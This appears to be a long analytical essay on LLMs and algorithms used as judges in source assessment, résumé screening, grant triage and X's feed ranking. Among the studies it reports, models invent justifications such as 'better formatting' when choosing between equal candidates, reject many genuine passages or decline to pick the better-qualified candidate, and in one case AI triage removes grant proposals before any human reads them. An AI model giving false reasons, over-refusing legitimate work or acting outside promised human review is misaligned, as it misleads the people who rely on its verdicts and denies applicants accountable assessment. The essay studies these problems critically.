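In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) start from how an LLM generates text, and their argument would apply to current systems too. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system picks one and repeats the process. They describe this as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry the learned probabilities. Nothing in the walk distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, so what looks like a conclusion is only the place where the walk ended. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but in their view it comes no closer to checking anything.

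The paper then divides human judgement into seven stages and matches each to a counterpart in an LLM. The human and LLM versions differ at every stage, and the paper calls these differences fault lines.

| Fault line | Human stage | LLM counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Sensory and social information | Text prompts |
| Parsing | Making sense of the situation | Splitting text into tokens |
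| Experience | Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Pattern recognition |
| Motivation | Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning and combining information | Combining parts of the text |
| Metacognition | Noticing one's own errors and uncertainty | Forced confidence and hallucination |
| Value | Judgement that is sensitive to values | Predicting probable words |

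Someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" can tell from the speaker's voice and face that it's a threat, while a model that gets only a transcript may treat it as neutral. Institutions often give human reviewers only text too, so this difference matters less for grant proposals than for job interviews.

The argument from random walks describes how a system picks words once it has the probabilities, but not what the probabilities depend on, which is the important question for an institution. After the words "the plan for losing the industrial partner is", the chance of "inadequate" could depend on the name of the applicant's university or, much as a good reviewer's opinion would, on the details of the plan. Both would be walks on the same graph, so it takes experiments to find out which one a model does. The paper also isn't independent support for the study of news outlets,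 since Walter Quattrociocchi is an author of both.

### Criteria that models know but don't use

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran a related experiment on 13 models, the most recent being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it what figure a named news source had given, and asked again. That figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sources varied in reliability and, separately, in popularity. A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when the source is reliable.

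Over nearly 670,000 trials, a source's reliability hardly affected how much the models changed their judgements. The correlation between the two was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for popularity was about twice as high, at 0.07, but still weak. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims and resisting false ones, but they took no more account of reliability. GPT-5 had the highest score for moving towards the truth (0.22) but an ordinary one for reliability (0.03).

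The models had some knowledge of which sources are reliable. When the researchers asked them to rate each source first, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of expert ratings. Asking for these ratings also made the models use reliability somewhat more, though the correlation with the expert ratings was still only 0.09. Models in the NewsGuard comparison likewise did fairly well when asked whether an outlet is reliable. It seems a model can apply a criterion when asked about it directly but largely neglect it in a judgement where it ought to matter.

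*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports the same gap for statistics. Six models criticised a source's impossible figures when they reviewed its claim alone. When they compared four sources, they chose the one with the impossible figures as most credible in 76 to 100% of cases, compared with 7 to 36% for a minimal version of the claim. The models apparently treated precise numbers as a mark of credibility. A funder's model might therefore catch a nonsensical sample size when asked about a proposal's statistics, but rank the same proposal first when asked which one is best.

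Newer models also sometimes reject too much. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 92 to 100% of invented news articles, but also 20 to 68% of genuine passages. The models had no way to check the genuine passages because the events in them happened after the models' training ended. This resembles the high rejection rates for reliable outlets, although the task is different.

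Some models use information about sources when they have it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether LLM judges accept a false claim more readily when several outlets repeat it. Two small models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even with a note that the reports were copies of a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but it's unclear whether it could have worked out without the note that the reports had a common origin.

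### National income as an unannounced criterion

An institution may also end up with a criterion it never considered. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, the models received one request at a time and approved them all. The researchers then made the models choose between two requesters who differed only in country. They paired 32 countries of the Global North with 80 of the Global South, in both orders and at four levels of academic seniority, and collected about 304,000 decisions.

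Averaged over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the requester from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, two small models that can run on a laptop, did so only 30% and 15% of the time.

Income affected the three large models' choices more than the label "Global South" did. The researchers' classification puts Qatar and Singapore in the Global South, and the large models rarely chose requesters from Qatar. If one Global South country was ten times richer than another, the odds that these models would choose its requester were nine to ten times lower. When countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the Global South requester was 48% for Claude, 60% for Gemini and 35% for GPT-4o. It was 11 to 13% for the two small models, so they preferred the Global North regardless of income.

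In a further test, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same for articles, but it chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for the professor's CV. Across the two tests, Claude's justifications tended to use words about need and limited resources when it chose poorer countries and PhD candidates, and words about reputation and responsibility when it chose richer countries and tenured professors. The models wrote their justifications after deciding, so AlDahoul and colleagues treat them only as stated reasons.

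List order also mattered. Being listed first multiplied the Global South requester's odds of being picked by 4.5 on average, and the models picked undergraduates almost exclusively when they came first.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than they might seem. The requests were identical apart from the country, so a model had no other basis for choosing, and helping the person with less access is a defensible way to break a tie. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, typically explaining that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. The researchers used one prompt for each type of request, and the PhD candidate's description mentioned dissertation research while the professor's gave no purpose. They have not yet tested whether nationality still matters when the requests differ in merit.

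For institutions, the more worrying result may be that the pilot did not reveal the preference. A university that tested its system with single requests would conclude that the system treats everyone equally, because the preference appears only when the decision interface forces a choice. The direction of the preference depends on which model the university installed.

### Relevant and irrelevant features of a résumé

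Hiring is a better setting for testing whether models apply stated criteria, because a job advertisement lists them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, began with 186 real job advertisements. For each one, they had an LLM write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made better versions by adding one, two or three of the preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing required qualifications. The better candidate in each pair has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so a recruiter should prefer that candidate. They used both Gemini and Claude to write the résumés, partly because a model may favour text it wrote.

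A screening model could pick either candidate in a pair or decline to choose. In some pairs, one candidate was better qualified. Criterion validity is the share of these pairs in which the model picked that candidate. In the others, the candidates had the same qualifications, described in different words, and different signals of race or gender. Discriminant validity here is the share of these pairs in which the model declined to choose. The table gives results for six of the nine models, with ranges where the two sets of résumés gave different figures. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

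| Model | Picks the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three apart | Declines to choose between equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The strong models clearly respond to qualifications. When one candidate was better qualified, most errors were refusals to choose, and the typical model picked the worse candidate in only 7% of its errors. Llama 3.3 70B declines so often that it looks poor at finding the better candidate but excellent when the two are equally qualified. Llama 3.1 8B almost always chooses someone, even when neither candidate is better.

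A refusal does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but if the employer's software treats the two as tied, the additional qualification has no effect. Castleman and colleagues suspect that applicants for competitive jobs often differ by a single qualification.

When models did choose between equal candidates, they sometimes invented a reason, such as "better formatting" for résumés with similar formatting. Irrelevant features also affected their choices. When résumés explicitly signalled a candidate's demographic group, for example through an award from that group's professional association, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs and other groups in 24% on average. When they had to choose, several models picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed hardly any difference. The researchers suggest that training against bias has overcorrected. The signals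 might explain some of the difference, since an award from an association of White professionals could count against a candidate because it looks odd on a résumé.

The test is easier than the work of real recruiters, who usually have to choose between a candidate with better references and one with more experience. A pair in which one candidate has both can't show whether a model makes that trade-off as the employer would. Castleman and colleagues therefore call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. On real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices was on average 9 percentage points lower.

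A model can also respond to the right criteria and still be sensitive to presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measured how often a decision flips when a résumé's presentation changes but the competence it describes does not. The model that was best at recognising qualifications was not the most stable. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their decisions in only 4 to 5% of cases, much less often than the LLMs, partly because they use so little of a résumé's content.

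### Close cases, and where people do worse

Several of these results fit the explanation that models apply the obvious criterion when the case is clear or the prompt asks about it, but give other cues more weight when the case is close. They agreed with the rating services about very good and very bad outlets but not about middling ones. The strong models nearly always noticed three extra qualifications but sometimes missed a single extra one. National income decided between requesters who were otherwise identical. This explanation is a conjecture, because no single study tested it across tasks. If it's right, a model can agree closely with experts on average and still switch criteria for applicants near the cut-off, for whom the criteria matter most.

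People also rely on cues, sometimes more than models do. Ibrahim and others emailed real researchers requests for datasets from a fictional Pakistani PhD student, an experiment that AlDahoul and colleagues used as their starting point. The student got significantly more replies when affiliated with New York University than with the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The large models' preference for poorer countries is roughly the opposite, although reply rates to real emails aren't directly comparable with forced choices between two requesters.

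In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans and three language models to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that people should keep doing something because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same source label on every comment, such as "written by human" or "written by AI", or no label at all, while the models rated the comments under every label. The labels carried no information, because people with AI assistance had written all the comments.

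| Judge | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "AI" | 3.84 | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| People, "human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is the average for all participants, who rated sound comments similarly under every label. The models' figures are also averages across the labels, which had no consistent effect on the models' ratings.

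People were far more lenient towards a bad argument if they thought a human had written it. The label "human with AI assistance" had the same effect (3.37), but "AI with human assistance" did not (2.59). Participants who saw a label that put the human first also spent about three minutes less on the task, perhaps because they relied on the label instead of the argument. Models would be better judges in that situation.

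Without a label, though, people rated sound and fallacious comments further apart than any of the three models did. This doesn't prove that people reasoned better, because a judge who uses more of the scale will show a bigger difference. But it does mean that the models' advantage came from ignoring the label rather than from recognising fallacies better. People were most lenient about hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were most lenient about appeals to nature and tradition.

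Nahar and colleagues limit their conclusion to fallacies in short comments, and other research suggests that it may not extend further. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models deferred more to an earlier answer when it was labelled as coming from a "human expert". It also cites a study by Schuster and others in which models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, until a less credible source repeated its claim several times. A model that ignores who wrote a comment may therefore still give too much weight to a professor's letter of recommendation.

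## Scores, cut-offs and applications no one reads

A model's verdict affects nobody until an institution attaches a consequence to it. Someone has to decide whether to ask the model for a yes or no, a score or a ranking, where to put the cut-off, and what happens to applications below it. Each of these choices changes what an applicant has to be good at and how good they have to be, even though it looks like a software setting.

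### Six ways to ask about one résumé

Roy and colleagues tested how much the decision interface matters. For each of 14 jobs in India, in software, law, hospital management, medicine and education, they had an LLM write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. They had four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) assess each résumé 20 times, because the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

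The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model's average verdict got worse when the candidate lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |

In 12 of the 14 jobs, an employer that asked Nemotron for a yes or no would shortlist the weakened candidate at least as often as the fully qualified one. If the employer asked for a score instead, the weakened candidate would score lower every time. However, the table counts only the direction of the change, and the drop may be too small to matter.

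With the rubric, the models marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected added preferred qualifications, but the share of missing required ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. MiniMax's result is odd because its scores did fall in nearly every job. Perhaps it inferred the missing skill from the rest of the résumé, since someone with three years of backend programming has probably written some SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An employer might choose a rubric because it is the easiest output to check, but get one that overlooks most of the missing required qualifications.

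The other two interfaces compare candidates. When the models saw two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second (58% more often for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek). When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but that doesn't strictly follow, because the models could also declare a tie. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest one did best when it was listed last and worse the nearer it was to the top of the list. In AlDahoul and colleagues' forced choices between requesters, being listed first was instead an advantage. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a general rule, and has to run each comparison in every order or test its own system.

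Ranking applicants against each other shows which of them is best, but not whether any of them is qualified for the post. A qualified applicant can come last in a strong pool and first in a weak one.

### Where the cut-off falls

Rejecting people by score requires a cut-off. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced the model's own yes-or-no verdicts. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. These cut-offs reproduced the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of between 78 and 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" cases that score above the cut-off and the share of "no" cases that score below it.

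These numbers don't show where an employer should set its cut-off. A cut-off of 56 reproduces Nemotron's verdicts, but those verdicts hardly ever changed when three requirements were missing, so high accuracy here only means that one of the model's outputs matches another. The range does show that a score of 65 can go with a "yes" from one model and a "no" from another. An employer that switches models and keeps its old cut-off has changed its hiring standard, probably without noticing.

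In one of the software jobs, for example, MiniMax gave the candidate with exactly the required qualifications an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the candidate lacked three of those qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when the candidate had all of them plus three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, MiniMax shortlisted all three versions every time. The last two rows of this table apply cut-offs that an employer might plausibly pick.

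| Rule | Three requirements missing | Exactly the requirements | Three extras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Shortlisted | Shortlisted | Shortlisted |
| Cut-off of 53 | Shortlisted | Shortlisted | Shortlisted |
| Cut-off of 70 | Rejected | Shortlisted | Shortlisted |
| Cut-off of 73 | Rejected | Rejected | Shortlisted |

The job advertisement is the same in every row. With a cut-off of 70, the employer applies the requirements it published. At 53 it waives some of them, and at 73, the best-fitting value for two of the other models, it rejects someone who meets them all.

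A single score also lets one qualification make up for another. For a mid-level backend engineer, the estimates in the study imply that MiniMax takes off about 8 points for missing SQL and adds about 9.5 for the three preferred qualifications together. If these effects simply add up, a candidate with all three but no SQL could outscore one who meets every requirement but has none of the three. The study did not test this, because no résumé combined removals with additions. GPT-OSS takes off about 20 points for missing SQL and adds only 6.5 for the same extras, so the candidate without SQL would still score lower. Although the advertisement calls SQL "required", it works more like a strong preference in MiniMax's scoring.

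An employer that means "required" literally can keep the requirement out of the score, for example by sending every résumé that doesn't list SQL to a person. Roy and colleagues recommend that organisations specify whether a missing requirement leads to exclusion, further checks or an authorised exception. In a separate experiment, they examine who may authorise an exception.

The experiment's résumés are synthetic and cover few kinds of career. Fifteen experts checked a sample of the edits, and about 20% of their 186 judgements disagreed with the intended order, even though the forms highlighted what had changed. The study doesn't follow anyone into a job or observe how recruiters use the scores. It covers only four models, so the exact cut-offs are of little use to an employer with a different one. The finding that cut-offs don't transfer between models seems much more likely to generalise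 than any of the numbers.

### Different scores for the same applicant

Commercial hiring software can also be inconsistent. For *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It posted ten identical advertisements for a technologist, created ten candidates with identical CVs, and had each candidate apply to one advertisement. It then sent all ten candidates to a single advertisement, and repeated the procedure for a legal officer. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

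If an applicant's average score is exactly at the cut-off, random variation gives them a roughly even chance of passing. An employer can reduce this variation by averaging several scores for each CV, as the résumé experiment did. But averaging won't remove a consistent preference for the wrong thing, which Privacy International also reports. It had ChatGPT write CVs from the job descriptions and left them unedited, with no companies or universities named. Both platforms scored these above the human-written CVs, which did name them.

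The tests can't show whether the platforms favoured AI prose or wording that matched the advertisement, because the ChatGPT CVs had both. If matching words explain the result, the platforms were using similarity to the advertisement as a proxy for suitability, and an applicant can increase that similarity in a minute without becoming more suitable. The tests took place in January and February 2026 and covered two roles. Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version, so its scoring may have changed since then.

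Names may cause similar gaps, although the evidence is mixed. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall relation between scores and surnames associated with India's protected castes. But GPT-OSS gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. One such pair can't show whether the name or chance variation caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a cut-off of 70 would reject the first application and keep the second. An audit that compares only group averages would miss this difference.

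Sometimes applicants can't find out whether a score existed. US hospitals use a platform called Thalamus Cortex to review doctors applying for residencies, the training posts that follow medical school. According to Labor Days, an employment-law commentary drawing on WIRED's reporting, physicians at a national meeting noticed applicants' grades changing on the screen. The company's chief executive attributed the changes to the display, which could get stuck when a user clicked too fast.

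One applicant, Chad Markey, received only rejections while similar classmates got interviews. His application described a medical leave as leave for "personal reasons". Using AI coding tools, he built an imitation of the system from the company's patents and ran it on 6,000 invented applicants. The imitation strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of a leave over "personal reasons". The company denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in Markey's cycle, but it does use AI to make grades from different schools comparable, which it calls grade normalization.

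Labor Days goes well beyond the evidence when it treats Markey's experiment as having found the reason for his rejections. Companies patent many features they never build, so a model based on the patents can't establish what Cortex did with his application. It also can't show that the hospitals would otherwise have interviewed him. Still, the company's own account leaves it with an evaluative role, because deciding that a grade from one medical school equals a different grade from another is a judgement of merit. A programme director who sees only the converted grade will take it as a fact about the applicant.

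### Rejection before reading

In June 2026 CRANE (2026), a network of UK cybersecurity researchers funded by UKRI, invited proposals for pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to award, in grants of up to £50,000. Its call document described a college of reviewers, an award panel and seven assessment criteria, including research quality, deliverability and value for money. CRANE also wrote that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions.

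In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had removed half the proposals before any person saw them. After academics protested, CRANE promised to look at all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

The wording of the call is worth comparing with what happened. A defender of the network could say that triage is a form of initial assessment, and that the panel did make the final ranking, of the proposals that reached it. But the call document also states that "reviewers and panel members will assess applications" against the criteria. Nobody did this for the rejected half, so those applicants had no reviewer who could be accountable to them. (One of the topics on which CRANE had invited research was how to maintain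 meaningful human control when people work with AI.)

Removing half the proposals may also have changed the standard. The panel's task included identifying applications that were "not fundable", a judgement about each proposal's own quality. If the network aimed to remove half of whatever arrived, the bar depended on the number and quality of applications, so a fundable proposal could be removed in a strong year.

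Advice to funders often treats this kind of triage as low-risk. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for the "administrative" stages of assessment, in which it includes pre-screening, and advises against it for peer review and final funding decisions. Whether pre-screening is administrative depends on what it screens for. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, separates formal eligibility, such as deadlines and mandatory forms, from merit, with a grey zone of interpretation in between. Checking for a missing signature is a formal test, but a program that removes half the applicants for being weak is judging merit and making the final funding decision for those it removes.

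Human reviewers overruled more than a third of the algorithm's flags in the "la Caixa" Foundation's pre-screening. The algorithm flagged 122 of 714 proposals, and Briefly reports that the two reviewers reinstated 46 of them. The foundation rejected the other 76, sent 638 proposals to peer review and funded 34. If it had relied on the algorithm alone, it would also have rejected the 46 proposals that the reviewers thought deserved a full review.

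The foundation funded 5.3% of the proposals that went to peer review. At that rate, about four of the 76 would have won funding. They were probably weaker than the others, since both the algorithm and the reviewers had marked them down, so the likely number is between zero and four. Leaving them out spared the peer reviewers about 11% of the proposals. That may be a fair exchange for a funder that struggles to find good reviewers, but four would be a large loss compared with the 34 proposals that were funded.

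The rescued proposals could also serve as a test of the algorithm. If they had been as strong as the rest of the 638, there would have been a 93% chance of at least one winning. So if none won, the flags were probably informative. Several wins would suggest that the algorithm often flags competitive proposals.

### What agreement with past decisions can show

UKRI is under heavy pressure to find a faster method. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that the number of grants UKRI funds halved over seven years while applications rose by more than 80%, which implies that the success rate fell to less than 30% of its earlier level. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Its plans, as set out by Innovate UK, include a test of triage by its own staff as well as the retrospective trial that compares AI with past decisions. The retrospective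 trial, at least, doesn't harm applicants, because their applications have already been decided.

When most applications fail, the AI's overall agreement with past decisions is almost useless as a measure. The "la Caixa" Foundation funded 34 of 714 applications, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with 95% of the foundation's decisions. A better measure is how many past winners the AI would have removed. Suppose a funder has 1,000 old applications, of which 50 won, and the AI's triage would have cut the bottom 300. If two of the winners are among those 300, the funder can estimate that the triage would remove about 4% of the applications its own panels would choose. If 15 are, the triage does no better than removing 300 applications at random.

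Disagreement in the other direction, when the AI gives a high score to a proposal that the panel turned down, is harder to interpret. The trial will record an error, but the panel may have been wrong. The panel's decisions are also an unreliable standard near the funding line, where winners and losers can have nearly identical review scores, as in the Dutch study that Trattner and LaRosa cite. Swapping two such proposals isn't a meaningful mistake, and a model that reproduces the panel's choice exactly may have learned something incidental, such as which university the winner came from.

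Past applications may also differ from future ones. UKRI publishes summaries of the projects it funds, so a model could recognise a winner from its training text without evaluating the proposal. Past applicants wrote for human reviewers, so an agreement rate based on their applications may not hold once applicants start writing for an AI.

A retrospective trial can therefore rule out a bad system. A triage system that would have rejected many past winners is not ready for use unless the funder is prepared to say that its panels were wrong. Passing the trial is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the system reproduces the panels' judgement fairly well, including any flaws in it. Trattner and LaRosa point out that a series of individually defensible decisions can still leave an important area unable to compete, and a system that agreed with all of those decisions would have the same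 effect.

### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

A live triage system gives its owner one-sided feedback, because most rejected projects never run. A funder will eventually hear that a weak project it paid for has failed, but it won't hear about a strong one it turned down. An employer can see how its recruits perform, but not how the people it screened out would have done.

A funder can measure the share of funded projects that turned out well, but not the share of good proposals that it funded. Suppose 100 proposals in a round would make excellent projects and the funder has money for 50. It could fund 50 excellent projects whether its triage is fair or removes every interview-based project, and its annual report would look equally good in both cases. The problem gets worse if the funder trains a new system on its past decisions, because the rejected interview-based projects will count as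 examples of bad proposals.

A funder cannot reliably tell whether a rejection was a mistake by checking how the applicant did a few years later, because the rejection itself affects what the applicant does next. The narrow winners in the Dutch study went on to get far more funding than the narrow losers, and Trattner and LaRosa note that the study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the gap. A funder that looked at later funding would therefore conclude that it had picked the right people, even if it had chosen between these applicants by lottery.

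Human screening has the same blind spot, since applications that UKRI's staff reject at the desk produce no results either. But human screeners judge proposals differently, so a strong proposal that one of them would have rejected may go to another. If a single model reads every application, the kinds of proposal it undervalues will be at a disadvantage in every round, and possibly at every funder that uses the same vendor.

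### Reading rejected files at random

The most direct remedy is to have people read some of the rejected applications. The number they need to read can be calculated, and it is higher than most people would guess.

Suppose triage has rejected 300 files, 6 of which merited funding, and the funder reads 30 of the 300 at random. The first of the six has a 270 in 300 chance of being outside the sample. If it is outside, the second has a chance of 269 in 299, because one of the unread places is taken, and so on. The chance that the audit misses all six is

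270/300 × 269/299 × 268/298 × 267/297 × 266/296 × 265/295 ≈ 0.53.

So an audit of a tenth of the rejections is slightly more likely than not to miss all six deserving applicants who were rejected. Larger samples improve the odds of finding one, but only slowly.

| Files read out of 300 | Chance of missing all six |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 53% |
| 60 | 26% |
| 90 | 12% |
| 117 | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one deserving proposal, the funder has to read 117 files, or 39% of those the triage was supposed to spare it from reading. This assumes that readers always recognise a deserving proposal. If they do so only two times out of three, the audit of 30 files has a 66% chance of finding none.

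A funder should therefore be careful about announcing that it checked 30 rejections and they were all correct. If 27 of the 300 rejected files merited funding, the check would still have a 5% chance of missing all of them. The audit does rule out a much larger number of mistakes, such as 60 deserving files, which is useful to know before a second round.

Other audit designs require less reading per round. If a funder reads 30 rejections in each of five similar rounds, with six deserving files in every pile, it has only a 4% chance of finding none. But it may take years to discover the problem, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Alternatively, the funder can concentrate on files just below the cut-off. If all six deserving files are among the 100 rejections with the highest scores, reading 39 of those 100 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the model's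 errors are small. An unusual proposal that the model scored far too low could be at the very bottom of the pile, so it makes sense to take part of the sample from the whole pile.

The readers also shouldn't know which files the model rejected, because they will look for reasons to explain a rejection they know about. If a few rejected proposals are mixed in with the others, the panel has to judge them on their merits. The reassessment that Times Higher Education describes could be an unusually good audit of this kind, because CRANE will review every proposal that its AI removed, which avoids any sampling problem. If it hides the AI's verdicts from the reviewers and publishes how many awards go to proposals from the rejected half, other funders will have a figure that almost no live triage system has produced.

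## Ranking and recommending content by model scores

Social media feeds have a cut-off too. The default "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. These figures come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026. X's ranking model predicts what a particular viewer will do on seeing each post, whereas an editor would ask whether the post is worth showing and might consider its importance or accuracy.

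The company's standard is relevance, and X (2026) explains in the README (the introductory document) of its code that the system infers what is relevant to people from what they have liked, replied to and shared. Predicted behaviour is therefore a proxy for relevance. A predicted reply is easier to check than a verdict on a grant proposal, because the reply either comes or doesn't, so the platform can keep correcting the model. But a correct prediction doesn't establish that the post was relevant, since a viewer may reply "this is a lie", as predicted, and still wish the post had never appeared.

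### From predictions to a score

For each post, the model estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of a list of actions. The system multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The README lists 15 actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights.

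Suppose a viewer could see either of two posts about a new cycle lane. One explains the route and the cost, and the other calls everyone who opposes the lane an idiot. The probabilities in this table are invented, but X has published the weights.

| | Explanation | Insult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of a report | 0.01% | 0.05% |
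| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.20 | **0.38** |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | **0.13** | 0.11 |

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −369 for a report. The insult therefore scored 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.04 − 369 × 0.0005, or about 0.38. By August 2026 the weight of a report was −234, on JOPR's reading, and X had cut the weight of a reply to 5, a figure that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also reports. Under these weights the explanation ranks first, although the viewer's predicted behaviour is the same.

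With the other 2026 weights unchanged, the order reverses again once the weight of a reply exceeds about 5.6. The August code also has an exception that can raise this weight to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. Under that exception, the insult would score 0.71 and rank well ahead. Real scores include many more actions and several later adjustments, so the example can't show which kinds of post gained from the change. It does show that choosing a weight is an editorial decision, even if the person who makes it never reads a post.

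JOPR points out that the formula uses the predicted probability that this viewer will report a post, not the number of reports other people have made. Some users misread the weights by dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to have any influence. Outsiders can't infer the company's values from the weights without also knowing how probable each action usually is.

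### What X took out of its code

X's 2023 code had hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Some of its rules were simple enough for anyone to state. For example, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

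Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, which Bekavac and Mayer audited in detail. The ranking model now takes the author's checkmark as an input and may raise or lower the score because of it, but the released code doesn't show by how much. Critics who could object in 2023 that subscribers got double the score can no longer establish that subscribers have an advantage.

In 2026 X replaced this system with one built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, which it adapted from its Grok models. The README describes a network that learns from sequences of past engagement and outputs the probabilities for the formula, not a chatbot that reads each post and judges its quality. X also writes there that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

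That claim is about how the system works out relevance, and the system still uses many hand-written rules alongside the model. The README lists filters for old posts, duplicates and muted keywords, and later steps that adjust the scores of repeated authors and of accounts the viewer doesn't follow. JOPR gives the settings in the August code. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to about fifteenth place.

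An author who asks why a post did badly can therefore get a partial answer. X could tell her that the post lost more than half its score because it was her third in the feed. Beyond that, X could say only that the model predicted few replies, because nobody wrote down what makes a reply likely. Publishing more code would help only a little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argues that the training data matters much more, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

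Outsiders could learn more by experimenting. X published a small trained version of its ranking model in May 2026. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's product head, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch in August that people can run the ranker themselves. Researchers might vary one feature at a time and see how the predictions change, much as others have done with résumés. They would still have to trust X that the published system matches the one it runs because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders can't confirm this for any code release.

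### Do people want what they engage with?

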